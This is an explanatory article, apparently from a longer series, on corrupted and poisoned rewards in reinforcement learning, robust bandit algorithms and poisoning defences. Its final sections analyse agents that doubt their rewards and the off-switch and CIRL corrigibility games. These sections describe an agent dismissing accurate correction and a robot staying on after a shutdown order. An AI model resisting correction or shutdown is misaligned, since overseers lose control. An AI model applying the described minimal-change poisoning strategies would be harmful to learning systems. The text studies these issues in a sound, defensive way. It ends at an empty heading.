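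Over the last 50 updates, the monitor measures how much the policy's action probabilities have changed, how consistently the policy has favored the same action, and how much its uncertainty has fluctuated.

The *trust estimator* runs less often, once every 1,000 steps. It sorts these measurements into two clusters, one stable and one unstable, by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each. The trust weight w of an experience is the probability that its measurements belong to the stable cluster. For example, if the clusters are equally large and the measurements are three times as likely under the stable one, w is 0.75. The researchers found that updating trust too often made it follow short-term fluctuations, while updating it too rarely made the agent slow to detect changes in the rewards.

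The *regulator* multiplies each update by w:

new parameters = old parameters − η × w × gradient of the loss

Here η is the learning rate and the *loss* is the quantity that training reduces. When w is 0.75, the experience changes the policy three quarters as much as it normally would. Trust can recover later, so the agent doesn't permanently discard a source of rewards.

The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forward. Each reward had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random number. The comparison algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient method.

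| Method | Mean return ± standard deviation | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 804.6 ± 136.6 | 383.1 |
| PPO with trust weights | 854.4 ± 103.3 | 633.5 |

The difference of 49.8 is weak evidence of a higher average. With five runs per method, its standard error is about 77, so it could easily be due to chance. It is unclear what the worst-case figure measures, although its improvement looks more impressive. The figure can't be the lowest of the five final returns, because 383.1 is about 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, and none of five results can be that far from their own mean.

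A second test corrupted rewards only in some of the robot's states. The mean return rose from 1,054.0 to 1,914.3, with standard deviations of 181.6 and 158.4, a much clearer improvement than in the first test. The false rewards in both tests were random numbers, so they did not consistently favour any wrong behaviour.

The researchers don't claim that the method works against an adversary that adapts to the agent. They acknowledge that the agent's internal dynamics may then contain no usable information about whether the rewards are credible.

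### Stable learning and truth

Stable learning is evidence of true rewards only if false rewards would probably have made learning less stable. Suppose learning settles down 80% of the time with true rewards and 20% of the time with random ones. Seeing it settle then multiplies the odds of true rewards over random ones by four. Now suppose a bug gives the delivery robot a full score whenever nobody answers the door. Learning also settles down 80% of the time with this bug, because leaving parcels on the step reliably gets a full score, so seeing it settle doesn't help distinguish the buggy rewards from true ones.

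In the mirror-image worlds of the corrupt reward model, the agent's trust weights would also be identical, even though the true rewards are opposite. The monitor adds only an assumption about how false rewards affect learning, and no information from outside the reward channel. That assumption may be reasonable for a loose sensor cable but not for a software bug.

Zhang and colleagues tested consistently false rewards by reversing the sign of every reward for the first 30% of training. Trust fell during this phase and recovered afterwards. But policies change rapidly at the start of training even when rewards are correct, so the reversal may not have caused all of the fall.

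In another experiment, the same researchers trained a network to sort items into ten classes, and for the first 30% of training they labelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6. The network's uncertainty fell quickly while the labels were wrong and stayed low after they were corrected, although accuracy eventually reached about 98%. The researchers report that uncertainty could distinguish the mislabelled phase from the later one fairly well. However, networks usually become more certain as they train, so the measure may partly have reflected which phase came first.

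The model that rewarded its own most common answers is a similar case. As its answers became more alike, they matched the most common answer more often, whether or not it was right. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on a policy's uncertainty as a sign of healthy training.

### Learning from a source known to lie

In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2026) tested whether people adjust their learning when told how reliable a source is. They asked 204 people to choose repeatedly between pairs of slot machines. In each pair, one machine paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. Participants never saw the true result. Instead, one of three computerised sources told them whether they had won, and a star rating showed whether that source told the truth 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. The researchers quizzed participants on these ratings beforehand and paid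 them a bonus based on the true results.

A source that is wrong half the time gives no information here, because it is equally likely to report a win whether the person won or lost, so an ideal learner would ignore it. The researchers measured how much more often people repeated a choice after a reported win than after a reported loss.

| How often the source tells the truth | Effect of a reported win on the log-odds of repeating the choice | The odds multiply by |
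|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.3 |

People learned less from less reliable sources, as they should, but the worthless one still influenced them. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after it reported a win than after it reported a loss. A simulated ideal learner showed no such effect.

People may still be able to ignore feedback they recognise as worthless. The researchers told participants that the source lied half the time, but not that this made its reports random, and some may not have worked that out. In an earlier study of 104 people, the researchers found no evidence of learning from a 50% source. That task was easier because participants dealt with only one pair of machines at a time. They suggest that keeping track of three pairs in the later study may have left people less able to filter out the useless reports.

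The errors were also one-sided. With the two unreliable sources, people learned from reported wins but showed no clear sign of learning from reported losses. They may have believed the good news and dismissed the bad as lies. A habit of repeating choices can produce a similar pattern, but it did not explain the full effect in the researchers' simulations.

People also gave more weight to reports that were more likely to be true given the machine they had chosen. This can be reasonable. If a machine pays out 75% of the time and the source is right 75% of the time, a reported win is true with probability

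(0.75 × 0.75) / (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) = 0.90

By the same calculation, a reported loss is true only half the time. But the calculation requires the learner to already know how good the machine is. A learner that wrongly believes a machine is good will discount the reports that could correct its belief.

### A changed world or a noisier channel

Large prediction errors can mean that the reward channel has become noisier, in which case the agent should learn less from each reward. They can also mean that the world has changed and the agent's estimates are out of date, in which case it should learn more. Experiments cited by Vidal-Perez and colleagues found that people do learn faster when their surroundings change and when observations become less noisy.

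A single error isn't enough to tell the two cases apart, but a sequence of errors often is. Suppose customers have been giving the robot 3 stars, and the next score is 1. The robot moves its estimate halfway towards each new score.

| What happened | Next four scores | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|
| Customers now give 1 star | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −2, −1, −0.5, −0.25 |
| The app adds or subtracts 2 stars at random | 1, 5, 5, 1 | −2, +3, +1.5, −3.25 |

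After the change, the errors have the same sign and shrink as the estimate catches up. With random noise, they change sign and stay large.

Errors are harder to detect when every score is 0 or 1. The app that flipped one score in five at random lowered the average for ringing the bell from 0.80 to 0.68. The average would also fall to 0.68 if the app worked perfectly and fewer customers were satisfied, and we can't distinguish the two cases from this action's scores alone. Other actions may provide a clue, because random flips pull every average towards 0.5. An action with a true success rate of 30% would appear to improve to 38%. If all the good actions seem to get worse and all the bad ones better on the day of an app update, the app is the more likely explanation, though calling a few customers would provide better evidence.

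The Monitor-Trust-Regulator method could treat a change in the environment as a faulty reward channel, because a policy adapting to new conditions also looks unstable. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added noise that averaged out to zero, and trust settled at a moderate level, which suggests that noise alone doesn't destroy trust. But their HalfCheetah experiments changed only the rewards, not the task, so they don't show how the method would respond if the environment changed but the rewards stayed reliable.

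### How many alarms are right

Even with a good detector, most of the rewards it flags can be sound. Suppose 1% of rewards are false, and a detector flags 95% of the false rewards and 5% of the sound ones. Among 10,000 rewards, 100 are false and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 95 of the 590 flagged rewards, or 16%, are false. The rewards it doesn't flag are very reliable, since only 5 of those 9,410 are false.

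The result depends heavily on how common false rewards are.

| Share of rewards that are false | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 33% | 90% |

A reward hacking detector can be much less reliable in use than its published results suggest. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small network to recognise reward hacking in records of agents working at a computer terminal. It caught 83% of the hacks with a false-alarm rate of 5%. About a third of the records were hacks, and at that rate 89% of the detector's flags would be right. If only 1% of records were hacks, 14% of its flags would be right. The detector also depended on the agents' written reasoning. With that reasoning removed from the records, it caught only 9% of the hacks at the same false-alarm rate.

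Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. If a monitor checks a sound training run at 16 points, and each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%.

Requiring two detectors to agree can help a great deal, but only if they make different mistakes. Suppose 1% of rewards are false, and each detector catches 95% of false rewards and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. If the detectors' errors are independent, 78% of the rewards flagged by both are false. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, like those of Kohli's judges, only 31% are.

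## Reweighting, checking and postponing suspect rewards

Even if most flagged rewards are sound, the learning process has to handle each one. It can keep the reward, give it less weight, send it to somebody to check, defer it until more evidence arrives, or drop it.

Suppose the robot makes 100 deliveries in the same way, and 70 customers are satisfied. A detector flags 20 of the scores. All 20 are ones, but only 10 of those customers are satisfied. The other 80 scores, 60 ones and 20 zeros, are correct.

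| Treatment of the 20 flagged scores | Estimated success rate (truly 0.70) | Variance, if all scores are equally noisy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep them | 0.80 | unchanged | none |
| Give them half weight | 0.78 | 5% higher | none |
| Drop them | 0.75 | 25% higher | none |
| Check five at random and apply the result to all 20 | 0.70 on average | adds a standard error of 0.04 | five checks |
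| Check all 20 | 0.70 | unchanged | 20 checks |
| Defer them until evidence arrives | 0.75 at first, then 0.70 | 25% higher at first | the wait |

Dropping the flagged scores leaves the estimate biased because those deliveries succeeded less often than the rest (50% against 75%). Keeping them all would give a closer estimate than dropping them if 18 had been deserved, since the true rate would then be 0.78.

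### Dropping a reward is not scoring it zero

Software often records a rejected reward as 0, which penalises the response in group-based training such as GRPO. For example, four responses to one prompt might have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and a suspect 1. The table shows each response's reward minus the group average, without the usual division by the standard deviation. *Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (Osband, 2026) uses the same simplified calculation.

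| Treatment of the suspect 1 | First response | Second | Third | Suspect response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Drop it before averaging | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | no update |
| Replace it with 0 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Drop it after averaging | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | no update |

Replacing the reward with 0 makes the suspect response less likely, even if it was correct. Dropping the reward before averaging means that response gets no update. The last row shows an easy programming mistake. The suspect 1 still raises the average, so the three remaining updates together lower the probabilities of their responses more than they raise them.

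Dropping a reward has the same effect as replacing it with the average of the others, here 1/3. Zeroing amounts to certainty that the reward is false, and keeping it to certainty that it is true. If the credibility of the suspect 1 is c, we can record c instead. The group average is then (1 + c)/4, and the suspect response's advantage is

c − (1 + c)/4 = (3c − 1)/4

The advantage is positive whenever c is above 1/3. If only 16% of flags are right, as in the earlier example, c is 0.84 and the advantage is +0.38, so zeroing the reward would push in the wrong direction.

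Dropping suspect attempts also removes deserved penalties. If the software drops every attempt that crashes the grader, a policy that can't solve a problem avoids a low score by causing a crash.

### A budget for false rewards

These calculations require some idea of which rewards are suspect, but some bandit algorithms need only a limit on the total damage. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, call this total C. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change that a fault or an attacker makes to any action's reward in that round. With rewards between 0 and 1, C is 50 if 50 rounds each contain a completely reversed reward, or if 500 rounds each contain an error of 0.1. The changes need not be malicious, and one of the paper's examples is a restaurant that becomes less pleasant during construction next door.

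Even a small C can ruin an algorithm that permanently drops actions. A few false early rewards can make it drop the best action, and it then never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Lykouris and colleagues run several learners in parallel, with the slower ones more robust to corrupted rewards. A learner that the algorithm uses in only 1% of rounds encounters about 1% of the corruption. When a slow learner rules out an action, the faster ones must drop it too. The algorithm doesn't need to know the total corruption, C, but the upper limit on its regret is roughly the usual regret multiplied by C and by the number of actions, K.

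Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, replaced this multiplication with an addition. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in periods of increasing length. In each period, it tries an action about 1/Δ² times, where Δ is how far the action seemed to fall short of the best in the previous period. It never drops an action for good, and it forgets everything before the previous period, so early false rewards have a limited effect. Its regret is at most on the order of

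K × C + the usual regret

With ten actions, C = 50 and a usual regret of 1,000, the additive bound is 1,500 and the multiplicative bound is 500,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the additive form has become a standard benchmark.

Some loss in proportion to C is unavoidable. If every reward is 0 for the first C rounds, no agent can learn from those rounds. The guarantee is therefore useful against a temporary fault but weak against a permanent one. If 1% of scores are false forever, C grows by 0.01 per round. With ten actions, the bound then allows a loss of 0.1 per round, however long the agent learns.

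The definition of C also matters when a fault depends on the chosen action. Suppose ringing the bell would satisfy 80% of customers, but a bug records a 0 whenever the robot rings it. In 10,000 deliveries, the robot rings only 30 times because ringing seems useless. By Lykouris and colleagues' definition, C is about 8,000, since it includes the scores ringing would have earned on every delivery, whether or not the robot rang. If we count only changes to scores the robot received, C is about 24, even though those changes were enough to hide a good action.

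Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* that this weakness is general. For any algorithm whose regret normally grows as log T over T rounds, an attacker who sees each choice before changing its reward can make that regret grow in proportion to T, with an expected number of changes that grows only as log T. The attacker has few rewards to change because an efficient algorithm soon stops trying actions that look bad.

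### Less weight where the learner is uncertain

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm for use against attackers of this kind, who see the choice first but have a fixed budget. In a linear contextual bandit, each option has a list x of d numbers, such as the distance to the customer and the weight of the parcel. The expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the agent estimates the weights by regression on past rewards.

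The agent's uncertainty about an option is

u = √(xᵀ Σ⁻¹ x)

where the matrix Σ summarises how much data the agent has about each combination of features. The agent chooses the option with the highest predicted reward plus a bonus proportional to u. It then gives that observation a weight in the regression of

w = min(1, α/u)

The weight is 1 for a familiar option and smaller for an unfamiliar one. It does not depend on the reward itself, so the algorithm does not estimate which rewards are corrupt, and an accurate but surprising reward gets the same weight as an expected one would.

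A corrupt reward that is wrong by c influences the regression by at most |c| × w × u, which is never more than α|c|. All the corruption together can therefore shift a prediction by at most αC times that prediction's uncertainty. Setting α to about √d/C makes this limit comparable to the effect of ordinary noise.

For a single action, u is 1/√S, where S is 1 plus the sum of the weights so far. With α at 0.1, the first reward gets a weight of 0.1. The weight rises to 0.2 after 20 tries, 0.5 after 80 and 1 after about 180. If the first ten rewards are all too high by 1, an ordinary regression gives an estimate that is too high by 0.91, with a calculated uncertainty of only 0.30. With He and colleagues' weights, the error is 0.55 and the uncertainty 0.67. The estimate is still poor, but the higher uncertainty increases the agent's bonus, so the agent keeps exploring.

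If the agent knows C, its regret over T rounds is at most on the order of d√T + dC, which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. If it doesn't know C, it must assume an upper limit on C, and a higher limit raises the regret bound even if every reward is sound. A limit of √T keeps the bound on the order of d√T. Over a million rounds, that limit allows about 1,000 completely false rewards, or one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors. If C exceeds the assumed limit, regret can grow in proportion to T. He et al. prove that every algorithm with near-optimal regret on sound rewards has a similar threshold.

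In experiments, robust algorithms did better than ordinary ones when rewards were heavily corrupted, but sometimes did worse when there was no corruption. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) reports that one robust weighted algorithm did worse than the ordinary algorithm when C was 0 but much better when C was at least 180. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (2026) studies choices that also use up limited resources, and gives the robust learner a valid upper limit on C. Without corruption, the robust and ordinary learners both lost 0.756% relative to the best policy. At the highest level tested, where 1,000 of 20,000 rounds contained false feedback, the robust learner lost 1.333% and the ordinary one 2.008%. A learner that knows C is 0 can give every reward full weight, which may explain the tie without corruption.

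Reweighting can also make corruption worse. Inverse-probability weighting, which corrects for uneven sampling, counts a reward 100 times if the agent had a 1% chance of choosing that action. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, point out that an attacker can wait until the agent picks such an action and get 100 times the effect from each change. An attacker who must commit before the agent chooses usually has no effect, because the agent rarely picks that action. Their algorithm limits how strongly a reward can affect each estimate without using the inverse probabilities. It extends the d√T + dC rate to problems where the true rewards also change adversarially, but it is too slow to be practical for general sets of actions.

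### Which rewards to check

If the agent can verify some rewards, it no longer needs a limit on C. Rangi and colleagues show that surprisingly few checks are enough. In their simplest method, Secure-ETC, the agent verifies every reward while finding the best action. It then repeats that action and ignores all further rewards, so later corruption cannot affect its choice.

The expected number of checks for each inferior action is on the order of (log T)/Δ², where Δ is the true gap between that action and the best one. With a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds, this is about 345 checks, before constant factors. Making the run a thousand times longer raises the number to only about 520, but halving the gap quadruples it. The number doesn't depend on the attacker's budget. Rangi and colleagues also prove that order log T checks are necessary to guarantee regret of order log T. A second method, Secure-UCB,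 achieves similar results without separating exploration from exploitation.

These guarantees depend on checks returning the true reward and on the value of each action staying the same. If customers' preferences changed after Secure-ETC had settled on an action, the agent would not detect the change.

With a fixed number of checks B, the agent can't always recover fully. Dividing B evenly among K actions gives B/K checks each, so the verified averages are accurate only to about √(K/B). An attacker with an unlimited budget can hide differences between actions that are smaller than this, so the worst-case regret over T rounds is at least on the order of T√(K/B). With ten actions and 1,000 checks, this is about 0.1 per round. Halving it requires four times as many checks.

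Unverified rewards can still help if the agent limits their influence. Secure-BARBAR, a third algorithm from Rangi and colleagues, verifies the same number of rewards for each action. It then averages all the rewards it observes for that action, but keeps the result within a limited distance of the verified average. With 100 checks per action and 95% confidence, that distance is about 0.14, plus a small margin that depends on the estimated gap. If the verified average is 0.60 and the observed average is 0.90, the algorithm uses about 0.74. Its regret grows with C or T/√B, whichever is smaller, ignoring factors of K and logarithms. The proof assumes the attacker cannot see the agent's choice in advance.

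Checking only the rewards that look too good can introduce bias. Suppose 60 of 100 customers are satisfied, and the log contains ten false 1s and ten false 0s. The errors cancel out, so the average is correct at 0.60. Checking and correcting only the 1s lowers it to 0.50. Developers can avoid this by checking a random sample of all the rewards, or separate samples of high and low rewards.

### Holding rewards in a queue

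A queue of deferred rewards needs rules for when to release or drop them. Suppose a flagged score starts with an 84% chance of being true, and an independent source confirms 90% of true scores and 20% of false ones, and contradicts the rest. A confirmation multiplies the odds that the score is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raises the chance to 96%. A contradiction multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.8, or 0.125, and lowers the chance to 40%. If scores are released above 95% and dropped below 10%, one confirmation is enough for release. After one contradiction the score stays in the queue, and after a second, independent one it falls to 8% and is dropped.

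The average number of rewards in the queue equals the rate at which they enter multiplied by their average wait. If 1,000 scores arrive every hour, the detector flags 5% and each flagged score waits ten hours, the queue holds about 500. The agent keeps learning in the meantime, so each released reward describes the behaviour of an older policy. Developers of language models must choose throughout training whether to wait for delayed results. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of training operations that waiting for slow attempts leaves computers idle, while continuing without them means training on outdated samples.

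Osband measured the effect of outdated samples in a simple task, where an agent guesses which digit an image shows and gets a reward of 1 if it is right. Ordinary policy-gradient training did much worse when the samples came from a policy more than three updates old. When they were 1,000 updates old, the agent learned nothing, and its error rate stayed at 90%. Reweighting each sample by how much more or less likely the new policy was than the old one to make the same guess reduced the error rate to about 8% after 10,000 updates. Every sample in this experiment was equally old, so deferring a few suspect rewards should do less damage.

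A more serious problem arises if the queue holds high rewards longer than low ones. Suppose an established delivery method succeeds 60% of the time, and the robot tries a new method on 100 deliveries a day that succeeds 70% of the time. The software releases rewards of 0 at once but holds rewards of 1 for three days.

| Days since the new method started | Zeros released | Ones released | Apparent success rate |
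|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 150 | 140 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 240 | 350 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 300 | 490 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 900 | 1,890 | 0.68 |

The better method looks worse for more than a week. The same thing happens when satisfied customers respond late, except that here the developers caused the delay. An agent that often tries new behaviour would be biased against everything new it tried.

Developers can solve this by basing the release date on when the robot acted, not on the score. If the software holds both ones and zeros for three days, the average of the released rewards is correct from the start, apart from random variation. In group-based training, developers can hold the whole group of responses if one reward in it is suspect.

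A deadline can turn a delay into a permanent loss. If the software drops one in five of the held scores of 1 because no evidence arrived in time, it releases 56 ones and 30 zeros for the new method each day. The method's apparent success rate then settles at 0.65, no matter how long the robot continues.

### Defences against poisoned rewards

*Reward poisoning* is the deliberate alteration of rewards to influence what an agent learns. An attacker's goal can leave a pattern that accidental errors don't. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) considers an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible to make the agent adopt a particular policy. The altered rewards make that policy better than every alternative by at least a margin ε. To avoid unnecessary changes, the attacker lowers a better alternative only until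 it is exactly ε behind.

The defender looks for alternatives at exactly that distance, since their true rewards may be higher than they appear. This gives a set of plausible true reward functions, and the defender chooses the policy with the best worst-case result over that set. This policy's true score is guaranteed to be at least as high as its score on the altered rewards.

In an example with four states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defender's policy 0.03 and the best possible policy 0.34. (The example's caption assigns −0.42 to the altered rewards, but the improvement it reports makes sense only if −0.42 is the score under the true rewards.) The defence requires a limit on ε. If the limit is too low, the defender follows the attacker's policy exactly. If it is too high and nobody has altered the rewards, the defender may abandon the best policy. Random noise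 added after the attack also weakens the defence, because the alternatives no longer score exactly ε below the attacker's policy.

A model can also learn a defence from simulated attacks. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, trained a small transformer that reads a history of actions and rewards and chooses the next action, without changing its parameters during the task. They created 200 bandit problems, each with its own attacker. The attackers learned to alter the rewards in the history to reduce the model's true reward, while the model learned to predict the best action from the altered history.

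The test problems had five actions and lasted 500 steps, and the attacker could alter 40% of the rewards. The table shows total regret, so lower is better.

| Method | Attacker trained against the robust model | Random alterations | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust model | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Same model without attack training | 63.6 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm | 106.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
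| UCB with extreme rewards removed | 86.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The robust model did far better against the trained attacker, but slightly worse than the other three methods against random alterations, because it had specialised in the attacks used in training. Its regret rose to 88.1 when an attacker could adapt to the history of the current task. A version trained against such attackers reduced this to 37.1, but its regret was higher than the original's when there was no attack (21.3 compared with 13.8). The method also requires someone to supply the best action for every training problem.

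Osband's method changes the policy update itself. It multiplies each update by a gate between 0 and 1:

gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−advantage × surprisal))

*Surprisal* is the negative logarithm of the action's probability under the current policy, so it is large for rare actions. For an action with 1% probability, an advantage of +0.5 gives a gate of 0.91, while −0.5 gives 0.09. For an action with 50% probability, the same advantages give gates of 0.59 and 0.41. The method therefore learns much more from rare successes than from rare failures, many of which come from outdated policies or software bugs.

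In the digit task, this reduced the error to about 2% with samples 1,000 updates old, compared with 8% for the probability correction. Osband also trained small transformers to reverse sequences, with several faults at once: outdated samples, occasional broken outputs, and 1% of rewards replaced by coin tosses. After 10,000 updates, the gated method could reverse sequences of about 13 tokens, while the best of the three comparison methods reached about eight.

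The gate does not protect against false *high* rewards for rare actions, which Osband calls "false delight" and considers the method's main failure mode. When a policy first exploits an error in the reward, the output is rare and the reward is high, so the gate is almost fully open. The weights used by He and colleagues instead reduce the influence of every unfamiliar observation, good or bad. That is safer if false high rewards are likely, but it slows learning from real discoveries. Osband suggests limiting both the advantage and the surprisal, which would be a compromise between the two methods.

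Some problems are hard to attack even when the agent has no special defence. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that assume rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. Suppose the robot can drive slowly, at medium speed or fast, and assumes that reward changes in a straight line with speed. Its predicted reward for medium speed is halfway between its predictions for slow and fast, so altering the rewards cannot make medium speed look better than both.

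This idea can be written as an optimisation problem whose solution shows whether any allowed reward function would make the attacker's chosen policy best by a positive margin, while leaving the rewards for following that policy unchanged. If one would, an attacker can succeed with changes that become rarer or smaller over time. If not, the total change needed grows at least in proportion to the length of training.

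They tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, using linear features that a neural network had learned. For each task, they collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 it classed as robust. The attacks succeeded in 97–100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88–95% of the robust ones, depending on the task and the measure of success. The result applies to one target policy at a time, so a problem that resists an attack aimed at one policy may be vulnerable to an attack aimed at another. The protection also limits what a robot can learn, because a robot that assumes a straight line between speed and reward could never discover that medium speed really was best.

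## What can go wrong when an agent distrusts its own rewards

So far, developers or fixed rules have mostly decided what to do with a suspect reward. An agent could make that decision itself, using everything it knows about the task. But developers also use rewards to correct an agent, and an agent that can reject false rewards can also reject accurate criticism.

### A channel that may be inverted

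Suppose a robot is 95% sure that ringing the doorbell is good. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that its reward channel is permanently inverted, so that it reports every good action as "bad" and every bad action as "good". The robot rings the bell, and the channel reports "bad". Either ringing the bell is good and the channel is inverted, or ringing the bell is bad and the channel works correctly.

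| Explanation | One channel reports "bad" | Two independent channels report "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good action, inverted channels | 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 | 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0095 |
| Bad action, sound channels | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405 |
| Chance that the action is good | 0.095/0.14 = 68% | 0.0095/0.05 = 19% |

After one "bad" report, the robot thinks the channel is 68% likely to be inverted, up from 10%, and that ringing the bell is still probably good. Ringing again doesn't change these beliefs, because the robot would get "bad" every time whether the channel is inverted or the action is bad. A second channel with its own 10% risk of being inverted is far more informative. If it also reports "bad", the robot's confidence that ringing is good falls to 19%. If it reports "good", the two reports cancel out and that confidence returns to 95%.

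The robot's reasoning is correct given its starting numbers. But if the true risk of inversion is only 1%, a single bad report should have cut its belief in the action to 16%. Because the robot overestimates the risk, it continues an action it should stop.

The distrust also affects how the robot judges other actions. Suppose it tries a new action that it considers equally likely to be good or bad, and the channel reports "good". Because the robot thinks the channel is probably inverted, it lowers its estimate of the probability that the action is good from 50% to 32%. If the channel was working correctly all along, praising good behaviour now discourages it, and criticising bad behaviour encourages it.

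### Arguments for and against doubt

The argument for letting an agent doubt its rewards is that some are false, the agent often has evidence about which ones, and weighing this evidence correctly works better on average than believing every reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that can move rocks and diamonds into a goal area but doesn't know whether its user likes or dislikes each of them. It can ask an expert, who answers truthfully, or a fool, who always says that the user likes both. If the agent believes every answer, it usually gets more observed reward by asking the fool and then collecting everything. But an agent that knows how the fool behaves has no reason to ask him, because it would learn nothing from his answer.

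More generally, an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability can't plan to move them in a direction it would prefer. Before the doorbell report arrives, the robot expects a 14% chance that its belief will fall to 68% and an 86% chance that it will rise to 99.4%. Weighted by those chances, the two values average 95%, which is its current belief.

An agent that distrusts its rewards has to know how often they are false and in what circumstances. Everitt and Hutter point out that it can't learn this from its own data, because it never observes the user's true preferences. The designer has to specify how those preferences relate to feedback, including what feedback would look like after tampering. Developers may already measure verifiers' error rates on trusted samples, but this helps little with faults that have never occurred before.

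The agent's evidence about its rewards may also come through the suspect channel, in which case even an ideal reasoner can settle on a bad state (Theorem 16). Decoupled feedback avoids this problem by letting the agent learn about a reward from another source. But most of the benefit then comes from that extra source, and developers could use it without giving the agent any say in how far to trust its rewards.

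The argument for letting an agent doubt its rewards is weakest where it assumes the agent will weigh the evidence correctly. Developers train an agent because its behaviour, and often its view of what is good, still needs correcting. If it judges rewards by that view, it will be most suspicious of the ones that would correct its worst mistakes. An agent that believes every reward has no protection against a broken sensor, but this is a good reason to allow doubt only when the agent can recognise the fault without relying on its opinion of its own behaviour, for instance from a crash report. It is not a good reason when the agent's only evidence against a reward is that the reward was unexpected.

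### The off-switch game

Uncertainty can also make an agent more willing to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or tell the human about the plan and wait for the human to let it continue or switch it off.

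Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot thinks the plan is 80% likely to be good, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch working.

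This reason weakens as the robot becomes more confident or the human less reliable. In the table, the human decides wrongly equally often for good and bad plans.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a human who never errs | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% of the time |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of the time |
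| 100% | 10 | 10 | never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with any real doubt about whether its plan is good strictly prefers to wait for a perfectly rational human's decision. A robot with no doubt will wait only if it believes the human never makes a mistake. Ignoring the human is sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

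A robot therefore defers to the human more when it doubts its plan and less when it doubts the human's decision. The robot at the door had a 5% doubt about its action and a 10% doubt about its channel. If wrongly continuing and wrongly stopping are equally bad, such a robot ignores a single report that its action is bad whenever it doubts the channel more than the action.

Designers can't solve this by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Robots that were too uncertain deferred more but did less useful work, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

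The game also leaves out much of what makes the problem hard. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* changes several of its assumptions. (In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns a human's goal while helping to achieve it. *Corrigible* agents accept correction and shutdown.) Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the human answers the robot's first proposal with an order to shut down. The robot learns that this proposal was bad, but it may have a better one for the remaining 99 rounds, so it stays on. Adding a "wait" response fixes this. The human can then reject a proposal without ending the game, so an order to shut down means that no proposal is worth having.

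The post also considers feedback that takes effort to give. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be nearly useless, so a sensible robot will sometimes act without asking. Most of the disobedient robots in the post's examples pause or look for more information. They are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected, which would be a much worse failure.

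*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, drops the assumption that the human knows everything the robot knows. If the robot can see that an alarm is false and the human cannot, the human may order it to stop because they lack that information. Even a perfectly rational human's order is therefore weaker evidence that stopping is best.

### When the robot's model is wrong

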